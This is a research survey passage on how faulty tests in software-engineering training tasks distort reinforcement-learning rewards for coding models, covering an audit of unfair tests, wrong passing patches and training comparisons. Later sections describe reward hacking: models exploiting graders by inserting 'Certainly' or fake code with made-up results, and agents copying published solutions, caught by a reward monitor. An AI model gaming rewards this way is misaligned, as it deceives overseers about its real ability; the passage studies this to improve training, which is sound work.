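*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes two common variants. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all the same. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Zhang and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which changes the size of the advantages but not which patches training favours.

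One group from their training runs closely resembles the invented one. The task, from an issue in the data library pandas, is to deprecate passing literal JSON text to the function `read_json`. The issue doesn't include wording for the warning, but the hidden test requires the developers' own sentence. All eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four failed only that test.

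### Judging each assertion

SPICE, ExLabel and the judges in SWE-rebench V2 rate a task as a whole. Zhang and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is a single check, such as a line requiring that a function return 3. They gave both models the problem statement, the tests, the reference fix and related repository code, but did not tell them how often anyone had solved the task.

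If either model flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct patch, a coding agent based on each model wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the problem statement but differs from the reference fix in the disputed detail. The agents ran the tests on their witnesses, and the task counted as flawed only if an assertion rejected a witness that the agent who wrote it judged to be a reasonable reading of the statement. In 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

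Running a witness proves that a test depends on the disputed detail, but whether a programmer could reasonably have chosen differently is still a model's judgment. In most of the flawed tasks, each model judged only its own witness.

Two models disagreed about a task from MONAI, a medical-imaging library. A user had reported that a conversion function added a dimension to NumPy arrays that had none. The user traced the problem to a particular NumPy function and illustrated it with the plain number 2. The hidden test also tries a plain number, so a patch that handles only arrays fails. One model judged that the issue covered only arrays. The other judged that a fix had to handle plain numbers too, or it would not address the cause the user identified. Both models had the same test result, but it didn't settle whether the issue covered plain numbers.

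### What the audit found

The two models judged the assertions of 2,001 tasks. In 1,091 of these (55%), the tests rejected a reasonable fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. About half of the flawed tasks had tests for behaviour that the issue doesn't request. Three other flaws each appeared in about a fifth: tests required unstated function names or other interfaces, exact strings, or arbitrary design choices.

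To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, the model they later trained, attempt each task eight times. In the sample of original tasks they used for training, the tests were unfair for 57 of the 77 tasks the model never solved (74%) and 85 of the 435 it sometimes solved (20%).

The gap hardly shrinks among tasks with only one fail-to-pass test, and it also appears in other ways of counting. This is evidence against the possible explanation that large changes are harder to write and come with more assertions that could be unfair.

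| How flawed tasks are identified | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| The audit's verdicts | 74% | 20% |
| Only verdicts that both models upheld | 68% | 13% |
| The audit's verdicts, tasks with one fail-to-pass test | 62% | 12% |
| Human labels from *PAIChecker*, larger pool of tasks | 61% | 21% |

The human labels come from the team behind *PAIChecker*, who compared issues with the pull requests linked to them. They look for five kinds of mismatch:

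- the pull request does more than the issue asks
- it is incomplete or introduces a new bug
- it finishes or corrects an earlier fix
- people added to or changed the request in later discussion
- the tests require exact text that the issue doesn't give.

They found a mismatch in 68 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (13.6%). They found one in 41% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

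The labels for SWE-bench Verified probably miss many unfair tests. They include only one task whose tests require unstated text, although other studies have found many. Similar omissions may partly explain why the audit and the human labels often disagree on SWE-Gym. Zhang and colleagues found unfair tests in 82% of tasks that *PAIChecker*'s annotators had marked for going beyond the issue, but also in 37% of tasks they hadn't marked. Among sometimes-solved tasks, the figures were 46% and 25%, so the two methods agree less on the tasks that matter most in training.

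*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards by the Qwen Team, also found that tasks a model never solves are much more likely to be low quality. Quality was judged by an agent that explores the repository and runs commands before rating the instructions and how well the tests match them. When given examples and the reference fix, the agent rated the match between tests and instructions with 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels.

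A task can be both unfair and too hard for a small model, so these percentages don't show how many tasks the model would have solved with fair tests. Repairs give better evidence because they add the missing requirements to the problem statement and, in all but one task, leave the tests unchanged. Zhang and colleagues accepted 184 of 588 attempted repairs. Most of the others failed checks for private names, leaks of the solution or requirements that didn't match a disputed assertion. They removed another 471 tasks without attempting a repair, often because a test relied on a private function that no fair description of the problem would mention.

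On repaired tasks, the model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts, compared with no change on 92 unrepaired tasks that it retried. One task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, required an operation to raise an error when a permission didn't exist, but the test also required an exact message. Adding a sentence with that message raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

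Some of the improvement comes from hints. A task from dvc, a tool for managing data files, also went from none to seven, but its repair had to include the name of the function that the test calls, which indicates where to make the fix.

### Wrong patches that passed

The model's attempts on 512 audited tasks produced 1,854 different passing patches. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if both judging models rejected it and a script confirmed that it broke something. The script had to give the same output for the original code and the reference fix, but a different output for the patch. By this rule, 484 patches (26%) were wrong. In one pandas task, five of six passing patches were wrong. One ignored the `into` parameter, which the tests never checked.

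This method detects only patches that break behaviour that already worked, so it misses incomplete fixes. The models agreed that another 172 patches were wrong, but no script confirmed this. GPT-6.1 Sol was also much stricter than Claude Opus 5.5, rejecting 1,088 of the passing patches compared with 705.

Unlike unfair tests, wrong patches were common at every level of difficulty. When tasks were grouped by number of successes, 19% to 36% of the passing patches in each group were wrong.

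### What people thought of the verdicts

Two of the researchers judged 105 cases without seeing the audit's verdicts or getting help from a model. They agreed closely with each other but less closely with the audit.

| Checked items | Result |
|---|---|
| 45 assertions that the audit had flagged | both people found 33 unfair |
| 30 assertions from tasks that had survived the audit | one person found 3 unfair, the other 1 |
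| 15 passing patches that the audit called wrong | one person found 10 wrong, the other 12 |
| 15 passing patches that the audit called correct | each person found 1 wrong |

Both people found all eight flagged assertions from never-solved tasks unfair, but only 25 of the 37 (68%) from sometimes-solved tasks. If the audit is wrong about a third of the sometimes-solved tasks it flags, the share of sometimes-solved tasks with unfair tests falls from 20% to about 13%. Both models also upheld the verdict for about 13% of them. The contrast with never-solved tasks would then be larger, but a curator who relied on the audit would discard quite a few sound tasks.

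The audit seems to miss few flaws. Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 79 tasks that the models had cleared without running anything, then had the models write witnesses for them. Only two of the tasks turned out to be flawed. This check used the same models, so it couldn't reveal flaws that both tend to overlook.

### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the harmful errors

A pass-rate filter drops tasks based on how often a model solves them, with no check of their tests. Developers often use one to remove never-solved tasks, which waste computing time. Since three-quarters of these tasks had unfair tests, the filter might also seem an easy way to clean up the data.

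Dropping never-solved tasks removes mostly the tasks with unfair tests that do no harm. In the three training runs on original tasks, the 57 never-solved tasks with unfair tests supplied 11% of the groups but less than 1% of the mixed groups, while the 85 sometimes-solved tasks with unfair tests supplied 19.5% of the mixed groups. Dropping the never-solved tasks would have removed 40% of the tasks with unfair tests, but only 4% of the mixed groups those tasks produced.

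The failed patches in a mixed group from a flawed task may really be wrong, in which case the group doesn't mislead the model. To check, Zhang and colleagues disabled the disputed assertions and reran the tests on failed patches. They could do this cleanly for 20 of the 85 tasks. About 30% of the failed patches then passed, and 26 of the 49 mixed groups contained at least one of these patches. If these tasks are typical, about a tenth of all mixed groups in training included a patch that failed only because of a disputed assertion. Some of those patches may still have been wrong in ways the remaining tests couldn't detect.

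A never-solved task can also mislead a model on the rare occasion that an attempt passes. In another moto issue, the user requests pagination for a function that lists accounts. One hidden test also requires pagination for a function that lists organisational units, which the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts in training, 30 made the requested change and failed only that test. One attempt changed both functions and passed. The standard formula gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 within its group of eight, so training strongly rewards the one patch that did more than the user requested.

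### Training on audited tasks

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues assembled sets of 512 tasks. The original set kept its statements and tests unchanged. The audited set had the same mix of never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks, and the untrained model solved almost the same share of both sets (48% and 50%). The two sets shared 314 tasks. Only 42 tasks in the audited set had repaired statements, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of replacing flawed tasks with others.

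A third set applied a pass-rate filter to the original set, replacing the 77 never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones. A fourth added tests to the audited set to catch wrong patches.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each set, with different random seeds. Each run had 80 steps, and in each step the model attempted 16 tasks eight times each. They picked the best version of the model from each run using 100 separate tasks, then tested it on 397 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on version 2 of SWE-bench Pro. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the scores across the three runs.

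| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% ± 2.1 | 53.5% ± 2.1 |
| Original with pass-rate filter | 61.3% ± 2.1 | 51.4% ± 3.0 |
| Audited | 62.6% ± 1.1 | 56.2% ± 1.3 |
| Audited with extra tests | 62.6% ± 1.0 | 57.3% ± 3.7 |

The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than those trained on original tasks, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. On each benchmark, the best model trained on original tasks beat the worst one trained on audited tasks, so neither difference is convincing by itself. Averaged over both benchmarks, all three models trained on audited tasks beat all three trained on original tasks. If the two training sets were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20. A standard calculation from the six averages puts the true gain between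 about zero and 5 points.

The average gain is much smaller than the 11.8 points from ExLabel's filter in a less controlled fine-tuning experiment. But the original set here was already better than ordinary SWE-Gym data. Zhang and colleagues had removed duplicates, known defective pull requests and unclear statements from the pool, and limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the set instead of 54%. An audit might therefore help more with untreated data.

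The difference appeared late in training. On the 100 tasks used to choose model versions, models trained on audited and original tasks scored similarly until step 40. By step 80, the audited-task models averaged 53.0%, while the original-task models had fallen from a peak of 52.5% to 48.0%. We would expect this if misleading rewards did gradual damage. But the gap could also come from never-solved tasks in the audited set that the model could eventually learn to solve. These supplied 6.9% of its mixed groups, compared with 2.6% for never-solved tasks in the original set. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

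The evidence against pass-rate filters is weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, training on the filtered set gave slightly better results than training on the original set. It gave worse results on SWE-bench Pro, where one run ended 5.7 points below the untrained model. Without that run, the filtered set would have produced a larger average gain than the original set. So a filter may help somewhat, even though it leaves the harmful errors in place.

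Training rewards did not show this. The model's average reward was highest on the filtered set, at 60.6%, compared with 57.8% on the audited set and 52.1% on the original. A developer who chose data by average training reward would have picked the filtered set.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used its agent's ratings to filter training tasks for one of its models. The model trained on filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about as well on SWE-bench Verified. This fits the result of the SWE-Gym audit, but the Qwen Team doesn't report repeated runs or sets matched for difficulty.

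Zhang and colleagues used only one model, one scaffold and one collection of Python tasks in their experiment. A stronger model would sometimes solve tasks that this one never did, and some unfair tests that were harmless here would then affect training.

### Could the stronger tests have shown an effect?

Adding the extra tests to the audited set made no detectable difference to the trained model's scores, which changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro. The tests caught too few wrong acceptances to show whether such errors harm training.

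Zhang and colleagues made the tests from the scripts that had exposed wrong patches. They kept a test only if the reference fix passed it and so did every other passing patch they hadn't counted as wrong. This guards against adding unfair tests, but it is very cautious. In a task from the data-checking library pydantic, five of seven passing patches were wrong. They dropped four of the five candidate tests, mostly because those tests rejected another patch that only one of the models had labeled wrong. The remaining test caught one wrong patch.

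The result was 493 new tests covering 143 of the 512 tasks. In a sample of 300 passing patches from training, 29% were wrong, and the new tests caught a quarter of those. So the tests reduced the share of wrong patches among those rewarded only from 29% to about 23%.

If removing every wrong acceptance would raise scores by 4 points, and catching a quarter of them would bring a quarter of that gain, the expected improvement would be 1 point. With three runs per set, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 5. Detecting a 1-point effect reliably would take roughly 50 runs per set.

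The benchmarks would also have missed part of any improvement, because their tests accept wrong patches. A model that had learned to write fewer such patches would score little higher unless someone regraded its patches with stronger tests.

Some direct evidence suggests that the model's behaviour hardly changed. On the 143 tasks, the new tests lowered rewards during training by about 13 points. But when the researchers applied the same tests to patches from models that had never trained with them, rewards fell by about as much, 13.2 points in one run and 14.5 in another. In the two pairs of runs compared, the models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the models trained without them.

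Strengthened tests had a much better chance of improving the trained model in *Arctic-SWE*, where Liu and colleagues found a gain from them, than in SWE-Gym-Verified. Of the 17,861 tasks that the *Arctic-SWE* agent audited in three collections, 5,351 (30%) had tests that accepted a plausible wrong patch, and the training comparison used only such tasks. In SWE-Gym-Verified, the new tests covered only about a quarter of the tasks.

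The copy of the model trained with stronger tests beat the best SWE-bench Verified score of the copy trained with the original tests by at least 3.6 points. By step 250, it was passing all eight attempts on 29% of its training tasks, compared with 41% for the other copy. Since the tasks were identical, some of the patches behind the other copy's higher figure must have been wrong.

But Liu and colleagues ran each version once. The three models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same original tasks differed by as much as 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so a gap of 3.6 points could be luck. The copy with stronger tests led throughout, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because successive scores from one run tend to be correlated.

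Other results in *Arctic-SWE* also suggest caution about how much curation can add. After fixing technical problems in their training system, Liu and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified with uncurated tasks from R2E-Gym. A later run on their curated tasks reached 65.0%. Both runs scored 38.3% on the first version of SWE-bench Pro. On the second version, the curated run scored slightly lower overall but 3.3 points higher on Python tasks. The two runs differed in other settings, and the researchers had used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of each model to report. Still, fixing the training system mattered more here than curating the data.

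### Which error should do more harm

Zhang and colleagues found a benefit from removing tasks with unfair tests but none from catching wrong patches. Based on research on noisy rewards, we would expect accepting wrong patches to be more dangerous than rejecting correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied errors that occur at random. With *r* for the rate of wrong rejection and *a* for the rate of wrong acceptance, as in the formula for benchmark scores, they define

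*J* = 1 − *r* − *a*.

This is the same factor that reduced a true gap of 10 points between two models to 7. In GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group of eight patches, the tests accept two of the five correct patches and none of the wrong ones, so *J* is 0.4 and the gap is 0.4 / 0.433, or about 0.92. As long as *J* is positive, training still favours correct answers, though more slowly. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, training makes the model worse.

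They tested this by training a small model on Python problems while randomly flipping its rewards. The model began at about 12.8% and reached 20.8% with accurate rewards. With *J* at −0.1, it fell to 0.2%. With *J* at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when all the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when all were wrong acceptances. Their theory doesn't explain the gap between those two results. In the theory, the direction of learning depends only on *J*, and progress late in training is faster when all the errors are wrong acceptances.

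Tests make consistent errors, though, not random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using deliberately faulty graders to train models to add and subtract decimals. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English. One of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally, so the error only delayed its learning.

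Wrong acceptances did more damage. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", a model learned to begin its answers with it, and its accuracy levelled off lower than with a fair grader. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended less on how often the grader was wrong at first than on what the model had to do to exploit the error. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from the studies they surveyed.

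The word "python" earned a reward from these graders on every problem, but a weak software test usually accepts a mistake specific to one task. A model that learns to ignore the `into` parameter in pandas gains nothing from that on pydantic tasks. This may explain why wrong patches did not become more common during the SWE-Gym runs. On the tasks with new tests, the share of passing patches that those tests would reject stayed near 19% throughout training.

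Zhang's separate experiment on short Python exercises found the same thing. The original tests accepted wrong programs from the first steps of training, but such programs did not become more common. With five runs per version, replacing the tests improved the final scores by 0.2 points, with a statistical upper limit of about 0.75. Zhang scored the models with the larger set of tests, so weak grading didn't hide the effect as it may have in the SWE-Gym experiment. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote single functions, so the result may not apply to agents that edit whole projects.

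Some shortcuts that tests wrongly accept do work across many tasks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes agents that searched for the published solution instead of working out the fix. This happened in only 4.3% of attempts on training tasks, but those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training rewards searching for the solution. Without a safeguard, the model's test results stayed high late in training while the share of solutions it reached honestly fell sharply.

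The Qwen Team added a monitor that reduced the reward when it detected such shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The shortcuts are close to what Egashira and colleagues saw with "python", and stronger tests couldn't have prevented them, because a copied solution is correct.

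Models can also learn general habits from unfair tests. A model that is often rewarded for reproducing the developers' wording, or for changing more than the issue asks, may do the same in other projects. Nothing similar happened in the arithmetic experiments, where the graders' wrong rejections led the models to make only harmless changes of format or language.

### What the audit cost

The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model fees, not counting the agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol. At that price, auditing the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would cost at least $42,000, far more than labelling them with ExLabel but much less than repairing them with Longtail-SWE's method. Auditing would also shrink the collection. Of the 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks audited, 1,087 remained, and the 9B model already solved 379 of those on every attempt.

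Most of the audit's work may be unnecessary. A single reading by Claude Opus 5.5, without witnesses or debate, matched the final verdict on 91% of the tasks, and one by GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 95%. Some of this agreement follows from the audit's design, because the audit cleared a task without running anything when neither model objected to its tests. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on tasks screened by a single reading, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain.
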